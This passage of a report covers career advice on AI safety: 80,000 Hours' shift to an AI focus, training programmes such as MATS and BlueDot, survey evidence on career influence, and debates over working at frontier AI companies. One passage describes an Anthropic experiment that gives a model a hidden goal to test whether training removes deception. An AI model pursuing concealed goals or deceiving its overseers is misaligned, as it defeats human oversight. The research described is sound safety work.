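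Critics also feared that fewer people would join the movement. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, discovered effective altruism while looking for ways to do good through his career. He was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He read on, came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in 2024 gave the largest share of his donations to AI. If there are many people like him, a narrower site could reduce the number who end up helping with AI, which would work against the decision's own aim.

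Zach Groff, who worked full-time on AI, cited a survey in which about 30 per cent of effective altruists said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their favourite cause. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to attract new people, such as older readers who respond to urgency. She argued that a smaller audience could still do more good if more of its members worked on the most important problem. Neither could say how many readers the site would lose. Koehler planned to test different ways of presenting the new focus and to interview users.

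The effect on student groups was easier to see. Noah Birnbaum helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, which encouraged students to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory course. He and the other organisers were already uneasy about this, because they presented the calls as advice on all kinds of careers but knew the advisers leaned towards AI. After the announcement, he expected to stop recommending the calls. Nick Laing, another critic, said that sending students there would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch".

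Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that if the advisers had strong views about where their advice should lead, it was far better to say so than to seem open to everything. Jason pointed out that an adviser can believe one thing and still help a client pursue another, as therapists do. 80,000 Hours never worked quite like that, since it cared more about helping the world than about helping its clients, but Jason thought it had moved further from making decisions with clients and towards recruiting for the jobs it considers best. Nanda is right that students are better off knowing this, and the announcement told them plainly, but those who want a different kind of advice still need another adviser.

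A commenter called JWS worried that he couldn't recall many podcast guests who had made a full case against the organisation's view of AGI, and he suggested inviting critics such as the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet. He thought more interviews with people from the AI safety community were unlikely to change the minds of listeners who already distrusted it. He also thought the staff would find more mistakes in their own reasoning if they had to answer a good opponent.

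The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to 80,000 Hours' plan to help AGI go well because he saw no credible way to build AGI safely in the time available. He wanted the organisation to campaign for a complete halt instead. Koehler replied that the new strategy included working out how a pause could succeed, but that she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and had less hope of getting the whole world to stop.

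Some of the anger was about tone. Laing objected to how cheerful the announcement was and said it could feel like a "kick in the teeth" to people working on global health and animal welfare. Bowerman apologised and said he didn't want anyone in those fields to feel bad about their work because of his organisation's conclusions.

### What would make 80,000 Hours change back

When 80,000 Hours described its new strategy in March 2025, it called the strategy a bet that might not pay off. It promised to identify signs that the plan was going wrong but did not publish a list of them, and it set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing direction.

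A commenter called untanglerfish asked for a firmer commitment, suggesting that 80,000 Hours could promise to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI models failed a stated test by 2030. This would reassure people in other causes that the focus on AI could not take over the movement for good. It would also protect staff from the common temptation to keep finding reasons to continue once they have hired people and built programmes for one purpose. By April 2025 nobody at 80,000 Hours had replied.

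Until January 2026, the 80,000 Hours website gave the chance of "AGI by 2030" as the reason for the change. The organisation then replaced this with "within the next decade", because its own forecast had moved later, and kept the same strategy. That may be reasonable, since a career adviser can usefully prepare people for 2034 as well as for 2029. But without a published test for when to reconsider the strategy, outsiders can't tell how far the date would have to move before the staff did so.

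Håkon Harnes, another commenter, asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI progress plateaued at an impressive level. Koehler said its reputation might well suffer, and that such a plateau would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. She still preferred to tell readers what the staff believed, including how uncertain they were. Siebe Rozendal thought Harnes had considered only the risk to the organisation's reputation, because an organisation that warned people early and turned out to be right would gain a great deal of trust.

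### The appeal of November 2026

In 2025 the organisation said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. When a commenter said he had avoided the field because it would "totally fry" his nerves, Koehler replied that this kind of problem was one reason the organisation didn't recommend AI work to everybody.

Rodriguez asked for much more in November 2026. She recalls that when people working on other causes asked her whether they should move to AI safety, she used to say something like "maybe", because many of them were already doing important work. She now tells them to switch if they think they could help.

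Part of her reason is that people she had regarded as sceptics had changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he later suggested AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. One commentator's change of mind is weak evidence about AI, especially when so large and so quick. Her political reasons are easier to check. California now requires the largest AI companies to report how they manage serious risks, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators examine their models, and members of Congress have proposed slowing down frontier AI. These developments are a stronger reason to move quickly into policy than to start a research career that takes years to build.

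Her practical advice is to learn the field and then produce something an employer can look at. Her colleague Luca noticed that people had trouble finding AI safety jobs, so he built a platform to match them with roles. Somebody who had seen it recommended him to 80,000 Hours, which hired him. For people who can't face the whole decision, she passes on advice from Calum Best, who spent two years stuck before moving from global health to AI safety. He suggests starting with one application, one conversation or one evening of reading.

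Her colleague Rob Wiblin wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) for the much larger number of people who can't change jobs. He argues that large majorities in America, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few treat it as one of their most important political issues. If they did, he thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to take part in such a race, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines made in a handful of factories and housed at known locations.

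Wiblin therefore asks readers to tell friends and colleagues what they think, to say it repeatedly on social media, and to contact their elected representatives. A conversation might persuade someone to take a full-time job in the field. These actions are very different from choosing a career, and their effects are harder to measure. Wiblin says each person's effect is modest, and his case depends on a very large number of people acting at once.

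### Courses, research programmes and fellowships

Most of the website's readers need some training before they can get a job in AI safety. They usually begin with a cheap, part-time programme.

University groups are often the first step for students. A typical group runs a free introductory course of about eight weeks, with readings and a weekly discussion, and accepts most applicants. Some groups also give career advice. In the forum discussion, an organiser called akash told 80,000 Hours that his group had made career advice compulsory in its course. Each student has an informal conversation with a mentor, and later fills in a planning sheet and discusses it for up to an hour with a mentor of their choice.

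Rodriguez recommends the online courses run by the non-profit BlueDot Impact as a good place to start. Participants read about AI safety or policy and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. In 2025 the main courses took about 25 to 30 hours, which people could spread over five or six weeks or fit into one. There was no fixed fee. Applicants fill in a form about their background and plans.

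SPAR, which began as the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, lets people try research without leaving a job or a degree. An experienced researcher proposes a project and chooses a few applicants to work on it, part-time and remotely, for about three months. Participants pay no fee and are generally unpaid.

MATS, short for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, is a bigger commitment and much harder to enter. Its scholars do full-time research with a mentor for ten to twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley or London, and some get extensions. Mentors set their own tests, choose their own scholars and turn away the great majority of applicants. MATS pays a stipend and covers computing costs, so scholars mainly give up the salary they would have earned elsewhere.

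Policy fellowships place people in the institutions that make or influence the rules. The Horizon Fellowship, for example, sends people with technical knowledge to American government offices and think tanks for up to two years. It chooses them through applications and interviews and pays them a salary. Critics have called this arrangement a way for donors to buy influence. In its half-year update, 80,000 Hours said it was particularly excited to see users of its job board win places at MATS and the Horizon Fellowship.

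These steps suit the advice to test one's fit gradually, because the early ones take a few evenings and the later ones may mean resigning. They are much harder to fit into a twelve-month deadline. Someone who took a five-week BlueDot course, then did a SPAR project, then joined MATS would spend about seven months in training, even with no gaps between them. If only a year remained, that would leave about five months for a first real job. Rodriguez's example assumes that the whole switch takes three months, which is realistic for an experienced manager or engineer who needs only a short course, but much less so for someone who has to learn how to do research.

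### Advisers that still cover other causes

Probably Good is the closest replacement for the old 80,000 Hours. It gives career advice across many causes and has compiled a list of job boards for people who want to do good through their work. Chris Leong, who works on AI safety, said in the discussion with 80,000 Hours that he had once hesitated to recommend Probably Good but now thought it much better. Animal Advocacy Careers does the same for people who want to help animals. Conor Barnes, who worked on the 80,000 Hours job board, suggested that readers could use all three organisations' listings, with his own covering existential risks and Probably Good's leaning towards global health.

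The Centre for Effective Altruism chose not to fill the gap. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wanted career resources that didn't favour one cause, and his organisation still promotes the movement's general principles rather than any particular conclusion. But he said it lacked the staff to write career advice or run an advisory service, and he hoped Probably Good would do much of this work. Nobody in the discussion offered to give specialist advice on nuclear security or on the parts of biosecurity unrelated to AI, although 80,000 Hours had suggested that someone start an organisation to do so.

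## Evidence that the guidance changes careers

80,000 Hours and the training programmes aim to move people into jobs they would not otherwise have taken. Most of the evidence that they succeed comes from people who made the move and later told a funder or organiser why.

### What people in the field say influenced them

Coefficient Giving pays for many of these programmes. It surveyed people in the field in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to see what its grants had achieved. In 2023 it heard from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising newcomers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a member of the foundation's capacity-building team. (Capacity building is the foundation's term for field-building.)

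The survey asked people to write down the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to pick from. Some answers were personal, such as "my partner", but 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence named in the top four | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
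| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

These are high numbers for an open question, but the respondents knew who was asking, and the foundation found some of them through organisations that do this kind of work. The grantmaker who wrote the post acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for some of the resulting bias when it uses the data. The foundation also funds so much of the field that anyone who named a programme was likely to name one it had funded. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when MATS was new, so its 2 per cent is weak evidence about MATS today.

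The 2020 survey was smaller and more selective. Eli Rose ran it with Claire Zabel at what was then Open Philanthropy. Rose wanted to hear from people whose careers looked especially valuable, so the team asked advisers in each field whom to invite. Some of these advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the survey, which Rose guessed took about three hours. Each respondent could claim $200.

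The answers depended partly on which influences respondents could credit. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent of the credit among 34 named organisations, pieces of writing and groups, but about 40 per cent on a measure that also included conversations with particular people. Those people received about 30 per cent. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer did well on several measures. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent of the credit given to groups.

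The movement's general survey, which doesn't require an invitation, drew about 2,000 people in 2024. Of these, 59 per cent said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, 45 per cent named personal contacts and 34 per cent named GiveWell. Getting involved takes much less than changing jobs. Nearly a fifth of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, which modestly raised the organisation's share; without them, it falls to 53 per cent.

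Individual stories are more informative when they include a plausible alternative career. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was weird and vague. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge persuaded him that he could try the field without being certain about it, and 80,000 Hours introduced him to people who worked in it. He later nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. He also credits a novel, a summer camp and the Cambridge effective altruism group, and says he already knew some of the people 80,000 Hours introduced him to.

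It can be hard to divide the credit for a career change. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks he might not have got there without the Harvard AI safety group, a chat in a hot tub with Redwood's chief executive, and an internship. If all three were necessary, a funder that evaluated them separately would be right to credit each with his whole career, but would count him three times if it added up the results.

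### Placements and alumni

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Employers have less reason to be grateful to 80,000 Hours than the people it advised do, so their answers are probably less biased in its favour. At the 45 employers that gave usable answers, the board supplied 20.8 per cent of the top candidates. The median satisfaction score was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although the board was now sending more weak applicants.

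A fifth of the best candidates is a substantial share, but some of them would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere, and most employers would otherwise have hired somebody else (the replaceability problem). The organisation's headhunters use a stricter measure, counting only people whom a hiring manager contacted and had not known about before. They found 647 in the last quarter of 2025. This measure excludes candidates the employer would have approached anyway, but it doesn't show how many got jobs.

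MATS, a training programme, claimed in its call for applications for summer 2026 that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked in AI safety or security and that around 10 per cent had co-founded a start-up in the field. According to an earlier MATS call, these figures cover only people who finished before 2025, so they leave out recent graduates who may still be looking for work.

In the 2024 MATS alumni survey, 78 per cent of the 72 respondents worked on alignment, some of them as independent researchers. But only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. It is probably below 78 per cent, because people with good news are more likely to reply.

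MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. According to the analysis of that survey, the share working at AI safety organisations was 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort, but the results should be treated as an upper bound. That caution is justified, because the table also implausibly lists all 18 respondents in one cohort as working at a frontier AI company. The alumni's reasons for valuing the programme are more useful. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference may only help someone beat another applicant to the same job, without making them better at research as a new skill would.

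BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni and says that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that rate held for all its alumni, more than 2,500 people would have found such roles. BlueDot's Dewi Erwan said in October 2026 that two to three thousand people worldwide work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot can't plausibly have placed nearly all of them, so either the rate applies only to some graduates or "impactful" includes many jobs outside AI safety.

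### What a fair comparison would need

Suppose a university group meets 200 students, and two of them end up in AI safety, both grateful to the group. A survey of people in AI safety would include those two, and their answers would suggest that the group works. It would miss the other 198, including any whom the group put off. Rose says that the 2020 data is mostly about success stories and captures very little about people who started down this path and then left it.

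Alumni surveys at least start from everyone who took part, but they don't show what those people would have done otherwise. MATS picks applicants who already have the ability and motivation for AI safety research. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, thinks that without such programmes junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. If he is right, many fellows would have worked in the field anyway, and the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how many careers MATS changed. MATS could still be very valuable because it makes them better researchers sooner.

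Economists had the same problem when they tried to measure how elite colleges affect their graduates. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) compared students who applied to and got into similar colleges but attended different ones. For men, the apparent benefit of attending a more selective college disappeared. Without a similar comparison, MATS and BlueDot can't rule out that the apparent benefit of their programs would disappear too.

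The obvious way to test a selective programme is to follow applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where that cutoff might be. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied, and 804 reached the stage of applying to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

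The line between the last offer and the first name on the waiting list is a much better place to run the test than the first big cut, from 1,991 people to 804. That cut relied largely on a numerical score, which suits the test, but applicants who barely passed it almost never got a place. MATS (2026) found that what people put in their applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, so people just above and just below the offer line were probably quite similar.

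With one year's intake, MATS could detect only a large effect. If 80 per cent of the 126 and 60 per cent of the 63 were working in AI safety two years later, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. A real gap of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance, so MATS would have to combine several years' intakes. It would also have to allow for rejected applicants who get in a year later, because they make the two groups look more alike. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the 2026 applicants had applied before.

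MATS has the rankings it would need to compare admitted and rejected applicants, but its outcome data covers only people it admitted. The publication tracker behind MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, for instance, has 584 entries and records only fellows' papers. MATS could start to fill this gap with little effort by writing to the 63 people on the waiting list. 80,000 Hours could run an even more reliable test, because it has to turn down many people who ask for a call with an adviser. It could choose among the borderline cases by lottery and ask everyone in the lottery a year later what they were doing.

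### The multiplier argument

Coefficient Giving's team relies on surveys, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* also makes what people in the field call the multiplier argument. Someone can spend a little time working on AI safety herself, or use that time to get an equally talented friend to work on it for the rest of his career. If she succeeds, she nearly doubles what she achieves in her lifetime.

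The grantmaker's two premises are how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easily she can persuade people as talented as she is. How long the recruit has left to work also matters. The table shows how many people a researcher who spends one year recruiting must bring in to make up for her lost research, assuming they start when the year ends.

| Years left for useful work | Recruits as good as she is, none of whom would have come anyway | Recruits half as good, half of whom would have come anyway |
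|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

If she has a full career ahead, recruiting is the better choice on almost any assumptions. With two years left, she may need to recruit four people, and she can't judge from the surveys whether that is realistic because they don't count the people who said no. The calculation also leaves out money, and the team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

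One commenter on LessWrong guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already put less effort into recruiting beginners. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research. The grantmaker answered that people, even some students, often go from getting interested to doing useful work in under a year. Her answer is relevant to the last row of the table, but the people she has seen are again mostly those who succeeded.

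A second worry is that field-building trains people who then make AI more powerful. One commenter offered a calculation with invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme sends 500 more to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Safety grows by 50 per cent and capabilities by 5, but the world may not be safer, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers may bring dangerous systems sooner. Someone from MATS claimed in the discussion that one new safety researcher would make up for perhaps 100 new capabilities researchers, or at least ten, and that eight MATS alumni go into safety for every one who goes into capabilities. On those numbers MATS does far more good than harm, but the commenter gave no calculation for the figure of 100.

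Another commenter argued that if people count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of this kind of work, the work has probably done serious net harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count a community with a long public record of worrying about AI. He thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He distrusts programmes that mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and prefers those that help others understand what is happening. The grantmaker thinks the benefits have outweighed the harms, even counting Sam Bankman-Fried, but she gives this as a personal judgement.

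Her most demanding claim is that many recent hires at organisations such as METR, Apollo and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help start a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, didn't know how many could do this, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt would rather see researchers keep doing research but spend more of their time recruiting and training others. That seems safer when timelines are short, because researchers give up less of their own work if the recruiting fails.

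### Rejected applicants and empty posts

MATS made offers to 5.7 per cent of its applicants in 2026. Kidd once put the rate at about 15 per cent, and even then he thought many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find anything better. Only 17 of the 445 applicants interested in policy and strategy got an offer. Rodriguez recalls that some of the lowest points of her twenties came while she was applying for jobs in effective altruism. None of the surveys counts people who start to switch careers and then give up.

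The employers' complaint that they can't find the right people also rests largely on informal evidence, often from people who run or fund training programmes. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which covered what the movement's organisations needed, received answers from 25 attendees at one forum and only seven other organisations.

Both complaints can still be true. Suppose ten organisations have one vacancy each, and the same 100 people apply to all ten, but only six meet the employers' standard. Those six get jobs, and the other 94 get ten rejections each. More than 99 per cent of the applications fail, yet four posts stay empty.

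The standard is high partly because experienced staff are scarce. Beginners need supervision, and the people who could supervise them are the ones every organisation is trying to hire. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so it can't take many more fellows, however good they are, until it finds more mentors. Another student therefore mostly adds to the number of people waiting for a place, while another manager or senior researcher may make room for several. One commenter on the multiplier post said field-builders are now shifting much of their effort towards operations staff, middle managers, recruiters and policy researchers.

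Employers also reject some good candidates. Over three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how highly mentors rated their performance there. Because selection was so competitive, the fellows may all have scored well, which would hide some of the test's value. Even so, the test probably kept out a few people who would have been good. Busy employers have more reason to rely on quick tests like this when weak applications increase, as they have on the 80,000 Hours job board.

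The applicant bears most of this burden. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving insure people it wants to try field-building. If the attempt failed and they couldn't find another decent job, the foundation would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, or at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person. The commenter expected the real cost to be much lower, because most people the foundation would want to insure could find a job within a few months.

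## Whether to work at a frontier AI company

Some of the best-equipped AI safety researchers work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. A researcher who takes a job at one may make those models less dangerous, but she may also help her employer build stronger models sooner or make it look more trustworthy than it is. Effective altruists have argued about this since at least 2017, when their largest funder took a seat on OpenAI's board.

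### Reasons to join

The case for joining assumes that these companies will build very powerful AI whoever works for them. Some of their staff work directly on reducing the danger, by looking for ways to make models do what people intend, writing the rules for releasing them, or stopping thieves from copying the "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) counts some of these roles among the highest-impact jobs for people who suit them, and argues that such work can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall.

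An insider also gets stronger models and more computing power. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models. His colleague Evan Hubinger was planning to build a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, with a helpful public goal and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to test whether standard training removed the deception. Almost nobody outside a well-funded company could build a model strong enough for that test.

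Good practice can spread between companies too. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which ties the development of stronger models to safety measures, and 80,000 Hours thinks it influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the policies are voluntary, and a company can weaken its own when competition gets tougher.

Even someone who changes nothing at the company gains career capital, because she learns how the technology and industry work and meets many of the people who will shape them.

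### Reasons to stay away

The companies are racing each other to build AGI, and most of their jobs, including those in sales and recruitment, help them go faster. That leaves everyone else less time to make AI safe or pass laws about it. Safety research can also speed the companies up. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Many researchers count RLHF as an alignment technique, but it also made ChatGPT possible and arguably sped up the whole field.

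One employee makes little difference to the speed of an industry. An anonymous adviser to 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher was an increase of 1 in 6,000. But if an employee brings dangerous AI even slightly closer, everyone who works on safety loses that time. If a year's work by 1,000 technical staff at a company brings dangerous AI six months closer, or about 1,000 working hours, each person's share is one hour. If 1,100 people work on AI safety, they lose 1,100 hours between them, more than half of one researcher's working year.

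On these mostly invented figures, if a safety researcher speeds up the company a quarter as much as an average colleague does, the field loses 275 hours a year. She works about 2,000 hours a year, so to make up for that she needs to be about 14 per cent more useful at the company than at a non-profit. If the field has 3,000 people, she needs to be 38 per cent more useful. An engineer who only makes models more powerful takes four times as many hours from the field and contributes nothing to it.

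In this calculation, faster progress does harm only by using up time. Some people think a delay could be dangerous too, because the world would keep making chips in the meantime and progress might then come suddenly. Jobs also differ greatly in how much they speed up progress. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who train ever larger models do most to bring transformative AI closer, and that people who build applications do much less.

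The job may also change the person who takes it. She works with people who mostly believe in the company, earns a salary she may find hard to give up, and usually owns shares that could lose value if the company slowed down. If she joined in order to warn the public about what she sees, she could lose the freedom to do so. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anthropic once had similar secret agreements, according to Carlsmith, but has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones.

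### The seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Under the deal, Karnofsky joined the board and oversaw safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and press for research on alignment and future policy problems.

The foundation valued this partnership more than anything OpenAI would do with the money, and it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on safety.

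Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for such a partnership largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of these advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Amodei was his future brother-in-law. The foundation disclosed all this and correctly forecast OpenAI's importance, but these two advisers were far from independent of the company.

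Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the foundation's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI had other large backers and didn't badly need the money, so he concluded that it was gaining the approval of people who worried about AI. Defenders of the grant reply that Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, was happy to have the foundation's support but would have managed without it. This answers the objection that the grant made OpenAI possible, but not Hoffman's objection that it gave OpenAI credibility.

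Karnofsky kept the seat for a few years. His defenders say he got the leadership to spend time on safety concerns, but they admit it is hard to establish what a single director changed. Outsiders can conclude that the grant gave the foundation access, but they have no good way to tell whether that access changed any important decision.

### Anthropic, and the attempt to remove Altman

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. They started the company in 2021 and said they wanted it to put safety first from the beginning. In 2023, one of its four directors was Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Singularity Institute who then led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and would eventually elect three of its five directors. Vox reported that the first five trustees came disproportionately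 from the effective altruism movement. They included Christiano; Zachary Robinson, then interim head of the foundation Effective Ventures; and a former managing director of GiveWell.

Anthropic's founding shows that insiders who lose faith in a company can take their expertise elsewhere, but it also added a strong competitor to the race. Some early investors seem to have believed that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Carlsmith thinks the company was genuinely reluctant to do so, since it made sacrifices to hold back, but that this reluctance did not last. A company's good intentions in its first year are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under commercial pressure.

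In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's non-profit mission would no longer bind them. He returned within days, and new directors replaced most of the old board.

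Toner and McCauley needed the votes of two other directors, and the board's stated complaint was about honesty, so it is an exaggeration to call this a failed coup by effective altruists, as some people did. The episode is better evidence about power inside an AI company. The directors had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but the staff could make the company worthless by walking out. This weakens the case for board seats as a way to control a company and strengthens the case that employees matter, although in this case they used their power to bring Altman back.

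### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours wrote in June 2023 that "many roles" at leading AI companies had high potential to reduce the risks, while warning that some could do substantial harm. In August 2024 it rewrote the advice and claimed that potential for only "some roles". Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained that the events of the intervening year, including Altman's return, had made the staff more concerned. In spring 2024, several senior people also left OpenAI's "superalignment" team, complaining of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised their work 20 per cent of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it, and dissolved the team after they resigned.

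80,000 Hours now recommends avoiding most other jobs at these companies, from research on stronger models to marketing, unless the applicant feels "awesome" about the leadership. It still holds that a harmful job isn't justified just because someone else would take it. It advises people who do join to keep savings and friends outside the company so that they can quit, and to watch for changes to their role, because some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

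The 80,000 Hours job board caused a sharper dispute. In 2024 a contributor to the EA Forum called on the organisation to remove all OpenAI jobs from the board. He thought OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and recklessly and had failed to prioritise meaningful safety work, so effective altruists should stop sending it free recruits. He made an exception for people who knew what they were getting into, but didn't expect the board to select for them. He feared that new staff without that knowledge would pick up a distorted idea of AI safety and become worse researchers.

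The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. He refused to remove OpenAI from the board, saying that a listing was not an endorsement and that a person could still do good work at an organisation whose mission he disliked. The board had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

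The weak point in this reply is that readers may still take a listing as a recommendation. In an earlier online poll with 140 votes, 55 per cent of respondents said that they hadn't known the board mixed jobs chosen for their impact with jobs meant to build career capital, and that the difference mattered. One participant in the 2024 dispute suggested splitting the board into a section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a section for everything else. Another asked what would convince the staff that a "safety" job was a sham. 80,000 Hours linked its listings to its article on AI companies, but it accidentally removed the links for a few weeks and restored them when critics complained. The poll's author thought changes made in 2023 had mostly solved the problem, but in August 2026 he called the board misleading again.

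### Using one's voice

By late 2026, much of 80,000 Hours' advice was for people who already worked at the companies. In October, it urged them to check whether their current project was still their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) or keep it from going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't (80,000 Hours, 2026). Rodriguez reported Claire Zabel's view that how these employees speak up may matter more than anything else they do there. She added that they will have this influence only until AI can do their jobs.

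In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff should object loudly and sometimes resign and speak publicly. He says this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because managers fear being unable to hire or keep talented people if staff decide they are working for the bad guys. OpenAI employees' threat to walk out in 2023 supports the second point.

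Individuals take a considerable risk. Wiblin reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings, giving each a different reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust, which it wouldn't fully describe, and the Wall Street Journal traced the dismissals to an investigation of leaks. Wiblin thinks the original reasons were probably a pretext. Whatever the real reason, other employees may now be less willing to speak.

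80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, written for frontier company staff, claims that dozens of current and former employees have used their influence well. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won some commitments. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left to found a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Only the first example shows the value of staying, while the other two are good evidence for taking a job at an AI company, learning from it and leaving.

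### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he eventually led the team investigating the foundation's main beliefs about AI. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave, sometimes called its constitution or "model spec". Carlsmith thought his background in philosophy suited him unusually well to this work. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years and wanted to see how one operated.

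He acknowledges a strong objection to the job itself. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He replies that a system might also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions, and that the spec affects other risks, such as what a power-hungry person could get a model to do.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world overall, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The AI industry seems worse to him without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would do instead. He doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether to work there, because a person's own work can do good even at a harmful institution. He accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care about safety, and that by joining he makes this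 worse.

He also took some precautions. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he speaks only for himself. He plans to live so that he could leave comfortably even if his shares fell in value. A reader asked why he would take shares at all, since someone who helps judge whether an AI system is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. The objection is fair because he could have avoided this conflict of interest by refusing the shares.

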